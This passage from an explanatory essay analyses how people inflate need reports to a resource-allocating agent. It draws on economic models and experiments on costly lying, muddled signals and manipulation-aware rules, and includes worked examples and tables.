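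The number of overclaimers affects only how long this takes. If one resident in a hundred were an overclaimer, average inflation would still end at 2, but it would be only 1.1 after ten weeks. If overclaimers were willing to state three times their need, and wanted at least that much, average inflation would settle at 3.

The result depends on what the overclaimers fear. If they fear a check against their true need, a limit of twice that need can hold even when everyone around them is inflating. If they fear only standing out, their limit depends on what their neighbours claim. An overclaimer willing to report twice what an honest neighbour with the same need reports will raise the claim whenever the neighbour does, and the town's claims will again grow without limit.

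Honest residents must also be willing to state double their need. A check that frightens overclaimers may well frighten Ana too, since by the end her report is as false as theirs. If the agent punished every overstatement it found, Ana would face the same penalty for getting the 10 hours she needs as an overclaimer would for trying to get 20.

### Case 3: some honest people stay literal

Suppose that 30 of the 80 need-seeking residents are literal reporters, who state their true need every week whatever the factor. The other 50 compensate, and the 20 overclaimers still stop at double. The new average inflation is *m*′ = 0.5*m* + 0.3 + 0.4. It reaches 1.39 after five weeks and settles at 1.4.

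The agent then credits 71% of each report. Compensating residents report 1.4 times their need, so they get all of it. Overclaimers get 143% of their need, and literal reporters get 71%, down from 83% in the first week, before anyone had adapted. This drop comes from the compensating residents, whose combined reports lowered the share the agent credits.

In the first week overclaimers took 107 hours beyond their needs, and all 80 honest residents shared the loss. In the long run overclaimers take only 69 extra hours a week, which is arguably an improvement for the town as a whole, since fewer hours go to people who don't need them. But all 69 hours come from the 30 literal reporters, whose average loss rises from 1.3 hours a week each to 2.3.

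Each person who stops reporting literally and starts to compensate leaves the remaining literal reporters worse off. If 10 residents are literal instead of 30, each of the 10 gets 60% of what they need. A single literal reporter in a large town would get about half.

Literal reporters also hold average inflation down. With 30 of them in the town, inflation settles even if there is no limit on what overclaimers report, because the literal reporters' part of the total never grows. It settles at 3, where compensating residents get what they need, overclaimers get the twice-as-much they want, and literal reporters get a third of what they need. Inflation settles only if literal reporters outnumber overclaimers. If literal reporters make up a fifth of the residents or less, reports grow without limit and the literal reporters' allocation shrinks towards nothing.

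The experiments that Abeler and colleagues combined give some reason to expect that real populations include literal reporters, though some of these people may stop reporting literally after several weeks of getting 71% of the help they need.

The literal reporters also cause pooling. Once inflation has settled at 1.4 and overclaimers stop at double their need, a literal reporter who needs 10 hours, a compensating resident who needs about 7 and an overclaimer who needs 5 all report 10, so the agent gives each of them 7.1 hours.

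### Subtracting hours instead of a share

The agent could instead subtract the same number of hours, *s*, from every report, choosing *s* so that the credited hours still total 800. In the first week reports average 9.6 hours against an average need of 8, so *s* is 1.6. If everyone compensates in full by adding 1.6 hours to their next report, the agent then has to subtract 3.2. The average report grows by 1.6 hours a week, whereas under the proportional discount it grew by a fixed percentage. By the tenth week it is 24 hours, which is three times the average need instead of 6.2 times.

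The slower growth does not make honest residents any better off on average. Each gets 1.6 hours less than they need every week. Ana gets 8.4 hours, much as before, but a resident who needs 4 hours gets 2.4, or 60% of that, while one who needs 12 gets 87%. The agent can still recover the first week's reports by subtracting the accumulated steps.

If overclaimers stop at double, *s* settles at 8 hours, and honest residents get exactly what they need. But the flat subtraction doesn't correct overclaimers' reports as the proportional discount did, because their exaggeration grows with their need. An overclaimer who needs 4 hours reports 8 and gets nothing, while one who needs 12 reports 24 and gets 16. It is also less plausible that honest residents would inflate their claims as much as this requires. One who needs 4 hours must report 12, three times the truth, in a town where even overclaimers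 are afraid to go beyond double.

### Case 4: a scale that stops at ten

Hours on a form have no obvious upper limit, but many scales, such as school grades, have a top mark. Suppose the agent asks each resident to score their need from 1 to 10, and all ten levels are equally common. If everyone doubles their score, people with needs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 report 2, 4, 6 and 8, and everyone with a need of 5 or more reports 10.

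The agent can still halve the lower scores and be right. But a score of 10 now covers six different needs, which average 7.5. If the agent credits that average, someone who needs 10 gets 2.5 points too few and someone who needs 5 gets 2.5 points too many. No discount can separate them, because their reports are identical. The ceiling causes this error even when there are no overclaimers or literal reporters. Even on a scale with no top, claims can end up in the wrong order if reporters seek more and differ in gaming ability.

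Residents would probably not all keep doubling their reports on such a scale. A resident who needs 5, and who dislikes getting too much as well as too little, would rather report 8 and get 4 than report 10 and get 7.5.

The agent's usual rule of one factor for everybody has a milder result. Suppose that residents may use fractions and that overclaimers respect no limit except the top of the scale. Honest residents start by telling the truth and compensate each week, as before. Average inflation then settles at about 1.26, because people who already report 10 cannot go any higher. With hours, it grew forever. Honest residents with needs of 7 or less get exactly what they need. Those with needs of 8, 9 or 10 all report 10, as do overclaimers with needs of 4 or more. The agent credits each of them with 7.9, which is less than the honest residents among them need.

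## Where exaggeration settles when lying is costly

Reports grew without limit in the last section because residents could state any number without consequence. The growth stops if each extra hour of exaggeration is worse for the reporter than the one before, as Kartik assumes in his model.

Each resident again wants 2 hours more than the agent thinks right, perhaps out of greed or perhaps because they sincerely believe the agent's standard is too strict. Let *t* be a resident's need by the agent's standard and *b* the extra they want. They lose points equal to the square of the gap between what they get and *t* + *b*. They also lose *k* times the square of their overstatement, so a larger *k* means a heavier penalty for lying. With *k* = 1, a resident loses 4 points for overstating by 2 hours and 16 for overstating by 4.

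Suppose the agent begins by believing every report. A resident who needs 10 hours and wants 12 will report 11, because exaggerating further would cost more than it gains. The agent notices and subtracts 1 hour from every report. The resident's best report is then 11.5 hours, and it rises to 11.75 once the agent subtracts 1.5. Each adjustment halves the gap between the overstatement and 2 hours, so the overstatement settles at 2 hours.

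In general, when the agent subtracts *c* hours, the best overstatement is (*b* + *c*)/(1 + *k*). It settles at *b*/*k*, where the overstatement equals the subtraction. Halving *k* to 0.5 doubles this level to 4 hours. If lying carries no penalty, as in Farrell and Rabin's puzzle about Sally, the overstatement never settles, because the resident always adds another *b* to whatever the agent subtracts.

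### The slope of the message rule

Kartik reaches the same equilibrium without going through repeated rounds of inflating and discounting. He looks for a rule that assigns a different report to each need and gives nobody a reason to use someone else's report.

Suppose a resident considers sending the report of someone who needs slightly more, by a small amount *e*. The agent would credit *e* more hours. Since the resident is *b* hours short of what they want, this is worth about 2*be* points. The report would have to rise by *e* times the slope of the rule, and each unit of that rise costs 2*k* times the current overstatement. The resident has no reason to move up or down when the gain equals the cost, which requires:

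slope = *b* / (*k* × overstatement)

When the overstatement is below *b*/*k*, the slope is above 1, so reports rise faster than needs and the overstatement grows. At *b*/*k* the slope is 1 and the overstatement stays constant. Kartik assumes that the person with the lowest need tells the truth, since there is nobody with a lower need to be mistaken for. The overstatement therefore starts at zero and climbs towards *b*/*k* as needs increase.

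Kartik works out a case in which needs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. On a 20-hour scale, wanting 2 extra hours corresponds to *b* = 0.1. The overstatement should then approach 0.1 (2 hours) when *k* = 1 and 0.2 (4 hours) when *k* = 0.5. His exact formula gives nearly the same results for someone in the middle of the scale, who needs 10 hours and overstates by 2.0 hours when *k* = 1 and 3.9 hours when *k* = 0.5.

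### A cost that buys nothing

The agent knows the rule, so it subtracts the exaggeration and credits the resident with the 10 hours it thinks right. The resident bears the burden of lying without deceiving anyone. Kartik acknowledges that this may look paradoxical, but a resident who told the truth would do worse, because the agent would read a report of 10 hours as a need of about 8.

The waste grows when residents lose less from a lie of a given size. At the resting point each resident loses *k* × (*b*/*k*)², or *b*²/*k*, which is 4 points when *k* = 1 and 8 points when *k* = 0.5. Halving *k* halves the loss from a lie of any given size, but the lies double in size and the loss grows with the square of their size.

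Suppose Ana lives in this town, wants exactly 10 hours, and dislikes lying as much as her neighbours do, with *k* = 1. If the agent subtracts 2 hours from every report, her best report is 11, an hour more than she wants, and she gets 9, an hour less than she wants. A neighbour with the same need reports 12 and gets 10.

If everybody were like Ana, *b* would be zero, and Kartik expects people to tell the truth in that case. In the earlier example without a lying cost, a town of need-seeking residents could keep reporting 1.25 times their need forever, with a discount factor of 0.8. With a lying cost of this kind, each resident prefers to exaggerate a little less and accept slightly too few hours. With *k* = 1, Ana's report falls from 12.5 to 11.0. The agent raises the factor to match, and her next report is 10.4. Any positive *k* eventually brings the reports back to the truth, though a small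 one does so slowly. A lasting exaggeration equilibrium therefore needs some residents who want more than the agent thinks right, or an agent that keeps discounting by mistake.

All of this assumes that each further step away from the truth costs more than the last, which Kartik calls a substantive but natural assumption. Someone who feels equally guilty about lies of any size has no reason to stop at 2 hours once they have decided to lie.

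### Running out of numbers

When there is no highest possible report, people can always report more than they need. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, prove that for any positive lying cost there is then an equilibrium in which every report is inflated and the receiver can still work out every need exactly. If *k* were only 0.01, residents would overstate by about 200 hours, and the agent would subtract 200 to get the true need. Each resident would lose about 400 points to lying.

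Kartik shows that when a scale has a maximum, claims cannot reveal everyone's exact need in any equilibrium where people with greater needs claim at least as much as people with lesser needs. The person with the greatest possible need cannot exaggerate, and people just below them have too little room to do so. In the equilibria he studies, people with lower needs can be told apart, while people with the highest needs all claim the maximum.

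In his formula, the separating rule reaches the top of the scale at 0.900 for *k* = 1 and at 0.801 for *k* = 0.5, so at least the top tenth of the scale must pool in the first case and the top fifth in the second. The actual pools are larger because some people who still have room to exaggerate prefer to jump to the maximum. His condition for the person who is indifferent about jumping puts the cut-offs near 0.862 and 0.758, or 17.2 and 15.2 hours.

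When *k* = 1, a resident who needs 17.24 hours and wants 19.24 loses 8 points whether they follow the separating rule or report 20. If they follow the rule, they report 19.24 and get 17.24, losing 4 points for the missing hours and 4 for the lie. If they report 20, they get 18.62, the average need in the pool, and lose 0.4 points for the missing hours and 7.6 for the lie.

| Need by the agent's standard | Report, *k* = 1 | Agent credits | Report, *k* = 0.5 | Agent credits |
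|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 2 | 4.8 | 2 |
| 10 | 12.0 | 10 | 13.9 | 10 |
| 16 | 18.0 | 16 | 20 | 17.6 |
| 18 | 20 | 18.6 | 20 | 17.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 18.6 | 20 | 17.6 |

Only people with the very highest needs get too little, which is an uncomfortable result. But the error is small compared with that under free talk, where this agent could learn only whether a need was above or below 6 hours. The agent's typical error (root mean square) is 3.5 hours under free talk, 0.7 hours with *k* = 0.5 and 0.3 hours with *k* = 1. Residents also do better with *k* = 1, losing less than 8 points on average, including the points they lose by lying, compared with 16.3 under free talk.

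The pool matters less on a longer scale. With *k* = 1 and 2 extra hours wanted, it covers about 2.8 hours whether the scale stops at 20 or 200 hours, which is 14% of the shorter scale and 1.4% of the longer one.

Kartik also compares listening to reports with letting the informed person decide. Letting residents choose would give each of them 2 hours too many. That is better than the typical error of 3.5 hours when lying is free, but not better than relying on reports that are costly to falsify. In his example, listening is better for the receiver whenever *k* is at least 0.25 and *b* is below 3/16 of the scale. However, his model has a single reporter and no fixed stock, whereas an agent with 80 hours could not let ten residents take whatever they liked.

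### When lies become very cheap or very expensive

As *k* grows, the overstatement *b*/*k* shrinks towards zero and the pool shrinks with it, until almost everyone tells the truth.

As *k* falls towards zero, reports climb to the top of the scale so quickly that the numbers distinguish hardly any residents. If residents want 2 extra hours, then for any *k* up to 0.0075 there is an equilibrium in which all of them claim the full 20 hours, including those who need nothing. Some information can still get through, because Kartik allows people to phrase the same claim in different ways at no extra cost. Some residents might write "20 hours" and others "20 hours, urgently", and the agent could learn from the wording whether the need is above or below 6 hours. The agent got the same information when talk was free, but now every resident claims the maximum.

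A modest lying cost can preserve information even when interests are far apart. When lying has no cost, reports convey nothing once residents want 5 extra hours. With *k* = 1, Kartik's result implies that they stay at least partly informative until residents want 25 extra hours, which is more than the whole scale.

### Credulous caseworkers and literal reporters

Exaggeration can also settle when lying costs nothing, if some receivers believe what they read. *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) studies a reporter who does not know whether the receiver is credulous. If the receiver is credulous with probability *α*, the reporter overstates by *b*/*α*.

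Suppose half of the town's caseworkers are credulous. A resident who needs 10 hours and wants 12 then reports 14. A caseworker who understands the game gives 10, while a credulous one gives 14, which is 2 more than the resident wanted. The risk of getting far too much keeps the resident from claiming more, but this works only for people who dislike having too much. A more-seeking resident would claim the maximum in the hope of meeting a credulous caseworker.

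Only the credulous caseworkers are deceived, and warning them can make things worse. When half of the caseworkers are credulous, the others can identify every need up to 15.2 hours on the 20-hour scale. If training reduces the credulous share to 30%, residents overstate by 6.7 hours instead of 4, and sophisticated caseworkers can identify needs only up to 12.9 hours. The training helps the caseworkers who stop being credulous, but those who remain credulous make bigger mistakes, and those who were already sophisticated learn less. Ottaviani and Squintani conclude that reducing the reporter's bias is safer than educating the audience, because it makes reports more informative.

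The reporter's outcome is different when many people read the same report. Kartik and colleagues consider a financial analyst who cares only about investors' average response. The analyst again overstates by *b*/*α*, but credulous investors' overreaction now exactly offsets the others' scepticism, so the analyst gets the desired average response. Kartik and colleagues see this as a reason for rules that separate a bank's research from its investment business, because such rules protect credulous investors without harming sophisticated ones.

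Literal reporters reduce exaggeration here too, and again lose out by doing so. Suppose a fifth of the residents always tell the truth, the rest want 2 extra hours with *k* = 1, and needs are spread evenly over a scale long enough for its ends not to matter. A report of 12 may now come from either group, so the agent cannot fully undo the exaggeration. The strategic residents settle on overstating by 1.67 hours instead of 2, and the agent subtracts 1.33 hours from everyone. The agent is right on average, but a strategic resident who needs 10 hours gets 10.33, and a literal one gets 8.67.

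*Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers* (Chen, 2011) models senders who may be honest and receivers who may be credulous. The equilibria feature exaggeration, scepticism and clustering of messages. Surprisingly, a strategic receiver may respond to a larger claim with a more moderate action. This can make sense if exaggerators crowd onto the largest claims, so that a slightly smaller claim is more likely to come from an honest sender.

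### Promises of six dollars

Laboratory results broadly support the view that reports are inflated but informative. Ottaviani and Squintani cite experiments by Cai and Wang in which senders with a large bias chose the highest available message, 9, in 57% of cases. Receivers still learned more than the standard theory of free talk predicts, though they learned less from high messages than from low ones.

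In *Communication in context*, Casella, Kartik and colleagues tested whether people adjust how they read an inflated statement. A sender promised a receiver a whole number of dollars out of $10 but could break the promise. If the receiver declined to play, each got $2. In a second version, two senders made competing promises and the receiver could choose between them. The researchers ran both versions with 189 students, who played eight rounds, and online with 596 senders and 398 receivers, who played once.

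| | Students, one sender | Students, two senders | Online, one sender | Online, two senders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average promise | $4.90 | $5.90 | $4.75 | $5.15 |
| Most common promise | $5 | $5 | $5 | $5 |

Competition led senders to promise more, but it did not significantly raise the average amount they gave or the amount receivers expected to get. Receivers were also no less willing to play, so they had not dismissed the promises as worthless.

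The meaning of a $6 promise changed most. Without competition, few senders promised $6, and more than half of those who did planned to give nothing. With competition, that share was below 20%. Casella and colleagues also tested whether receivers were more likely than chance to expect the promised amount or a dollar less. Only $5 promises passed this test without competition, while both $5 and $6 promises passed with it. Among the students, receivers who saw a $6 promise under competition most often expected $5.

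The online results were weaker. After a competitive promise of $6, 44% of receivers took the number literally and expected exactly $6. The comparison also rests on few cases, since students playing without competition promised $6 only 32 times in all eight rounds. Students promised $7 in about a fifth of competitive cases, though receivers did not find that promise persuasive and senders gave little after making it. The researchers' simple model does not explain why so many senders tried it.

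The experiment did not include a discount rule, and the senders were offering money instead of asking for it. Its most useful result for the town is that people reinterpreted the promises without any feedback between rounds. They seem to have inferred from the competition that promises would be inflated. Residents who know the agent has a limited stock might adjust in the same way before they see any discount.

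It is less certain whether exaggeration then stays at one level. In an experiment by Minozzi and Woon (2016), two senders with private preferences sent competing messages to one receiver over a large range of possible values. The senders consistently exaggerated, and did so more over time, and communication broke down. Models of learning and of limited strategic reasoning only partly explained this. The lying cost may have been too small for exaggeration to settle within the experiment, or the senders may not have been moving towards an equilibrium at all.

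### If only deception is costly

Casella and colleagues end by asking why a false statement should trouble someone when the listener understands it correctly. The same question applies to Kartik's model.

In Eilat and Neeman's (2023) *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, a sender is penalized only for leaving the receiver with a different belief from the one the receiver should have formed under the shared convention, so an exaggeration that the receiver correctly discounts carries no penalty. Suppose a third of residents have a high need, everybody wants help, and the agent helps only those who are at least 50% likely to have a high need. If deception carries no penalty, the agent learns nothing and helps nobody. If a resident with a low need would lose as much by convincing the agent of a high need as the help is worth, residents can report truthfully in equilibrium, and the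 agent then helps the third with a high need.

When needs vary continuously and residents want somewhat more than the agent thinks right, a higher cost of deception has the same effect as a smaller *b*. Residents either reveal their needs fully or pool in ranges across the whole scale. Kartik's mixture of exact reports below and a pool at the top never occurs, because moving the agent's belief up by an hour costs the same at every level of need. If residents' exact needs can be revealed in one part of the scale, they can therefore be revealed throughout it.

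Under this assumption, Ana would face no penalty for reporting 12.5 to an agent that multiplies by 0.8, because her report deceives nobody. The town would also have no reason to retreat from reporting 1.25 times the need, or double it, as long as everyone understood the convention.

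## When reporters differ in how easily they inflate

In Kartik's model every resident finds lying equally hard, so the agent can work out how far each of them has overstated and subtract it. This no longer works if some residents inflate more easily than others. Suppose the agent credits every report in full. One resident needs 12 hours, dislikes forms and reports 12. Another needs 8 but has a cousin who knows which phrases add hours, and also reports 12. The agent cannot tell from the number alone whether a resident needs a lot of help or is good at gaming the form.

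*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyses signals that mix two traits in this way. One is the *natural action*, which is what a person would do if nothing depended on it, and the other is gaming ability. In the town, the natural action is to report the true need. As the incentive to send a high signal grows, because more is at stake or because the signal is easier to alter, the signals reveal more about gaming ability and less about natural actions. Showing the signals to additional observers can therefore worsen the information of those who already had them. If a charity also starts giving out help based on the same forms, people gain more by exaggerating, and the agent learns less from the forms than before.

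### A report with two unknowns

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, add a receiver who chooses how heavily to rely on the reports. They write a resident's need as *η* and gaming ability as *γ*. The report *x* and the allocation *Y* are then:

*x* = *η* + *mβγ*

*Y* = *βx* + *β*₀

The agent chooses *β*, the share of each additional reported hour that it credits, which is the same as the discount factor. It also chooses *β*₀, a fixed number of hours that it adds to or subtracts from everyone's allocation. The number *m* measures how easily residents can alter their reports, and is the same for all of them. If *β* is zero, nobody gains by exaggerating, so everyone tells the truth.

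Frankel and Kartik show that people would report in this way if they wanted as many hours as possible and lost (*x* − *η*)²/(2*mγ*) by overstating. Each extra hour claimed brings *β* hours of help, but the loss it adds grows with the size of the overstatement. Residents stop when the two are equal, at an overstatement of *mβγ*. Someone with twice the gaming ability overstates by twice as much. The formula also fits people who all lose the same amount from a given overstatement but differ in how badly they want the help, which *γ* then measures.

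These are more-seeking reporters, held back only by the cost of exaggerating. Suppose that *m* is 1 and that needs average 10 hours, with a standard deviation of 1 hour. Gaming ability averages 2, also with a standard deviation of 1, and is unrelated to need. If the agent chooses *β*₀ so that it is right on average, each resident gets:

10 + *β* × (need − 10) + *β*² × (gaming ability − 2)

Gaming ability is multiplied by *β* twice because *β* determines both how much residents inflate and how much of the inflation the agent credits. The average squared error is:

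(1 − *β*)² + *β*⁴

The (1 − *β*)² comes from giving people with different needs allocations that are too similar, and the *β*⁴ comes from rewarding gaming ability.

If the agent credits each additional hour in full, *β* is 1 and the error is 1, provided the agent also subtracts the 2 hours by which residents overstate on average. It would do equally well by ignoring the forms and giving everybody 10 hours. If it gave people whatever they asked for, the error would be 5.

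### Re-estimating every week

Suppose an agent notices the problem and sends assessors to a sample of homes each week. It compares the true needs with the reports, finds the weight on the reports that best predicts need, and uses that weight the following week. If residents were responding to a weight of *β*, the new weight is 1/(1 + *β*²).

In the first week, the agent credits additional hours in full and finds that it should have credited half, so it lowers the weight to 0.5. Residents now gain less by exaggerating, so they exaggerate half as much, and the new reports are reliable enough that the agent should give them a weight of 0.8. The agent raises the weight, and residents exaggerate more.

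| Week | Weight the agent uses | Squared error once residents respond | Weight that would best fit the new reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.313 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.450 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.291 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.356 | 0.65 |
| Long run | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0.68 |
| Best rule under commitment | 0.59 | 0.289 | 0.74 |

Frankel and Kartik give the three weights as 0.68, 0.59 and 0.74 for this case. The weekly path and the errors follow from their formulas by arithmetic.

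The long-run weight of 0.68 is a fixed-point rule because, when residents face it, they send reports for which 0.68 is the right weight. Frankel and Kartik prove that exactly one fixed-point rule has a positive weight whenever gaming ability is unrelated to need or rises with it.

In the earlier town, people answered each cut with a larger claim. Here a deeper cut makes exaggeration less rewarding, so people make smaller claims and the agent can partly restore the weight it gives them. This difference suggests a rough test for a receiver that has just lowered its discount factor. If reports then fall, reporters are probably weighing what they gain by exaggerating against the downside. If reports rise, they are compensating for the cut, whether or not they are honest.

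The adjustment can also keep overshooting indefinitely. By the same arithmetic, when need and gaming ability vary equally, the weights settle only if *m* is below 2. If *m* is 3, the agent ends up alternating between a weight of 0.87, with an error of about 5.2, and a weight of 0.13, with an error of about 0.76. In the high-weight weeks, its error would be much smaller if it ignored the forms.

### Holding the weight down

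The fixed-point rule makes the best use of the reports the receiver gets, but a different rule would lead to more informative reports. Frankel and Kartik prove that a receiver who can commit to a rule should put less weight on reports than at any fixed point with a positive weight. They call this flattening the rule, because allocations then rise less steeply with reports.

They split the error into two parts. *Information loss* is the error that would remain even if the agent made the best possible use of the reports, and *misallocation loss* is the extra error from using them badly. At the fixed point, all of the 0.318 is information loss. If the agent lowers the weight slightly, from 0.682 to 0.67, residents exaggerate less and information loss falls by about 0.008. Misallocation loss rises by only 0.0006, because a small step away from the best use of the reports does almost no harm.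 Each further step adds more misallocation loss, and at a weight of 0.59 the next small step would add as much misallocation loss as it removes information loss. Information loss is then 0.258 and misallocation loss 0.031.

Commitment reduces the error only modestly here, by about 9%. Among residents whose gaming ability is unrelated to their need, the best committed weight is always at least 79% of the fixed-point weight, however easily they can inflate. Commitment helps more when the people with the greatest need are the worst at gaming. With a correlation of −0.5 between need and gaming ability, the error is about 0.53 at the fixed point and 0.43 under the best committed rule. With a correlation of +0.5, it is about 0.15 in both cases. Frankel and Kartik expect a negative correlation among online sellers, because those who pay for fake reviews may also cut corners on quality. A negative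 correlation is just as plausible for home help, since illness and exhaustion make forms harder to fill in.

The flatter rule is worse for people with high needs. Under it, the agent starts everyone at 3.4 hours and adds 0.59 hours for each hour reported, whereas at the fixed point it starts at 2.2 hours and adds 0.68.

| Resident | Full credit, minus average inflation | Fixed-point rule | Committed rule |
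|---|---|---|---|
| Needs 12, average gaming ability | 12.0 | 11.4 | 11.2 |
| Needs 12, never inflates | 10.0 | 10.4 | 10.5 |
| Needs 8, average gaming ability | 8.0 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| Needs 8, twice the average gaming ability | 10.0 | 9.6 | 9.5 |

Someone who needs 12 hours and exaggerates as much as the average resident does worst under the committed rule, while someone with the same need who never inflates does slightly better under it than at the fixed point. Both still get less than 12 hours. The hours they lose go to people with below-average needs, who get more than they need without having done anything wrong. The town may reasonably decide that an hour too few is worse than an hour too many. Squared error would then be the wrong measure, and the best weight would be different.

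An honest need-seeking resident who knows the rule would instead report whatever number gets them the hours they need. They would report 14.6 if they needed 12 hours, and 7.8 if they needed 8, because the 3.4 hours that everyone gets mean a true report of 8 would get them slightly too much. If everyone did this, the reports would lose no information, and flattening the rule would not improve them.

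### Why the promise is hard to keep

Once the agent has committed to a weight of 0.59, its assessors will find that a weight of 0.74 fits the reports better. On this week's figures, the higher weight would cut the error from 0.289 to 0.258. If the agent follows this advice, residents exaggerate more and the error rises to about 0.37. The current figures always make the committed weight look too low because they don't show the exaggeration it prevents.

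The weekly adjustments in the table show the same difficulty. In the fourth week, the agent happens to choose a weight of 0.61, which is almost the best possible, but it immediately moves away from that weight in response to the new data.

A receiver with competitors also has little influence over how people behave. If a bank relies less on credit scores than its rivals do, borrowers hardly change their behaviour, because they still want to impress the other banks, and the bank just makes worse decisions than its rivals. Frankel and Kartik therefore treat the fixed point as a prediction of what competitive markets will do, and suggest that a government could improve accuracy by intervening. They apply the same reasoning to university admissions, where more competition between colleges may lead to less accurate selection. A single large receiver, such as Google ranking websites or Amazon ranking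 products, can more easily keep its weight low, because people adjust to its rule. So can the town's agent, as long as no one else uses the forms.

The model considers only linear rules for turning reports into allocations, and in slides for a talk on the paper, Frankel and Kartik (2020) note that nonlinear rules can usually do better. The model also assumes that the receiver cares only about accuracy. A receiver who wanted to spare people the effort of gaming would make allocations even less sensitive to reports, while an employer who benefits from that effort might do the opposite. Frankel and Kartik find a version of the same result without differences in gaming ability, when the only problem is that reports bunch at a maximum score.

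### Rules that anticipate gaming in Kenya

A receiver would not need to learn from repeated mistakes if it knew beforehand how people would respond to each possible rule. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, developed a way to estimate those responses and tested it with 1,557 people in Kenya. Lenders there use records of people's phone use to decide how much to lend them, so customers have an interest in learning which habits raise their borrowing limits.

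The researchers built a smartphone app that recorded phone use and paid rewards. To measure how easily people could change each habit, they randomly assigned participants simple rules that paid them for, say, making more calls or receiving more texts in a week. People changed their outgoing communications more readily than their incoming ones, and their texts more readily than their calls. Complicated measures, such as how much the length of someone's calls varied, were harder to shift than simple averages. Participants also differed considerably in how easily they could change their behaviour, and those who described themselves as tech-savvy found it easier.

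Björkegren and colleagues then built these responses into the calculation of the rule. Their method chooses the weights that should fit best after people have reacted to them, whereas ordinary methods choose the weights that best fit past behaviour. It therefore tends to give less weight to habits that people can easily fake and more to habits that are harder to fake, even if those were less informative to begin with. Frankel and Kartik similarly suggest that credit scores should rely more on the length of a borrower's credit history and less on how much credit the borrower is currently using, if the history is harder to alter.

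In the final phase, the app offered people up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if it guessed that they belonged to a particular group, such as high earners. The rules that anticipated manipulation classified people more accurately than standard ones. The researchers also varied how much participants knew about the rules. Disclosing the details made the standard rules perform 17% worse on average, but the adjusted rules only 6% worse. The smaller drop is encouraging for any receiver who owes claimants an explanation, because an agent whose rule works only if it stays secret will find it hard to tell Ana why she got 9 hours.

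The experiment is a demanding test because the app openly invited people to act like someone they were not. It is also easier than many real cases, because the researchers could measure manipulation against how each person behaved without a reward. A town that has always handed out help based on forms has no such record. The rewards also weren't tied to a particular amount that anyone needed, so the results apply to people who want more, not to people seeking a specific amount they need.

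Björkegren and colleagues also simulated a lender that keeps retraining an ordinary rule. The rule used three behaviours, and the most informative was also the easiest to fake. Its squared error was 0.27 on the data used to build it and 3,961 once people responded. After a thousand rounds of retraining, it was still switching between high and low weights on the easily faked behaviour, with errors of about 11,600 and 565. Their own rule, which anticipated manipulation, had an error of 1.94, or 10.83 when the simulated lender overestimated the cost of manipulation by a factor of two and ignored the links between behaviours. The researchers chose these numbers to make a point, and real swings would presumably be smaller. Training the ordinary rule on the data from all earlier rounds together dampened the swings, but it then took several rounds to settle and still performed worse than theirs.

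Their method does not protect against the temptation to re-estimate the weights. A standard rule trained on people's behaviour under the adjusted rule would have different weights, and people would start responding to those.

### When skill at gaming is worth knowing about

So far, gaming ability has been only a nuisance to the receiver. Frankel and Kartik also consider a receiver who partly wants to find people with high gaming ability, perhaps because students who are good at preparing for tests may be good at preparing for other things. In the numerical example, if gaming ability is more than about 38% of what the receiver wants, the receiver should put more weight on reports than at the fixed point. The extra weight encourages gaming, which now carries information the receiver wants.

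In *Stakes and Signals*, Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024) found evidence of this in Brazil. The government used a national exam, the ENEM, to measure high school quality, so many final-year students took it whether or not it affected their own future. From 2009, Brazil's selective federal universities replaced their own entrance exams with the ENEM, some immediately and others five or more years later. Since most students attend university in their home state, the exam mattered a great deal to students in some states and much less to similar students elsewhere. The researchers compared how results changed as universities switched, using data on about 2.5 million final-year students at schools that took part consistently.

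Higher stakes widened the score gap between private and public school students. When all of a state's federal university places came to depend on the exam, the gap in average scores across the four main subjects grew by 0.11 standard deviations, or about 9%. Private school students' scores rose, while public school students' scores hardly changed. A private school student who would previously have just qualified for a programme of middling selectivity could now get into one at the 58th percentile of selectivity. Gains were especially large at private schools that focused on exam preparation.

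Reyes and colleagues found that the scores became better at identifying promising students, although a simple reading of the theory would predict that they became worse. The correlation between scores and staying at university and graduating rose by roughly 10 to 30%, depending on the measure. It also rose among students on the same programmes, so the increase cannot just be due to high scorers getting into universities where more people graduate. The results for earnings were inconclusive because the available wage data came too early in the students' careers.

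One explanation is that private school students learned useful skills and not only tricks for passing the exam. Their answers to individual questions show that they improved across a wide range of skills, and that they tended to improve most on the skills that better predicted success at university. There would be no reason to expect this if they had learned only tricks. Some students may also have made little effort while the exam did not count for them, in which case their earlier scores were a poor measure of what they could do.

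This does not contradict the 2019 result, which concerns what signals reveal about natural actions. Universities care about how students will perform, and the ability to prepare for an exam seems to be part of that. Ambitious students were also already preparing for the universities' own exams before the switch, which mainly gave them and their schools a different exam to prepare for. The comparison was therefore not between gaming and no gaming.

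The town needs to know whether people who can produce a convincing form are also more likely to need help. They may be, if *γ* mostly reflects how badly people want the hours and those in difficulty want them most. Somebody who spends three evenings on an application may well be more desperate than a neighbour who gives up after ten minutes. But if *γ* reflects education, free time or a knowledgeable cousin, there is little reason to think it goes with need, and relying on the forms would direct help to people who already have more support. In Brazil the scores became more informative and more unequal at the same time, but a university could at least argue that it was choosing the students most likely to graduate.

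### Making a measure harder to game

A receiver might instead try to reduce gaming by asking for evidence that is harder to manipulate. Gans and Kominers (2026) show in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* that this can increase gaming. It happens when evaluations set prices, such as wages or credit terms, and gaming accounts for most of the variation in the measure. Making the measure harder to manipulate then leads the market to trust it more, and this trust grows faster than the scope for gaming shrinks.

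A small example reproduces the effect. Suppose the town scores each form as the evidence of need plus *λ* times the polish of the writing. Need and polish vary equally among residents and are unrelated, so an agent that uses the score as well as possible will credit 1/(1 + *λ*²) hours for each point. A resident therefore gains *λ*/(1 + *λ*²) hours for each extra unit of polish.

| Effect of polish on the score (*λ*) | Hours credited per point | Extra hours from one more unit of polish | Rise in the score relative to its spread |
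|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
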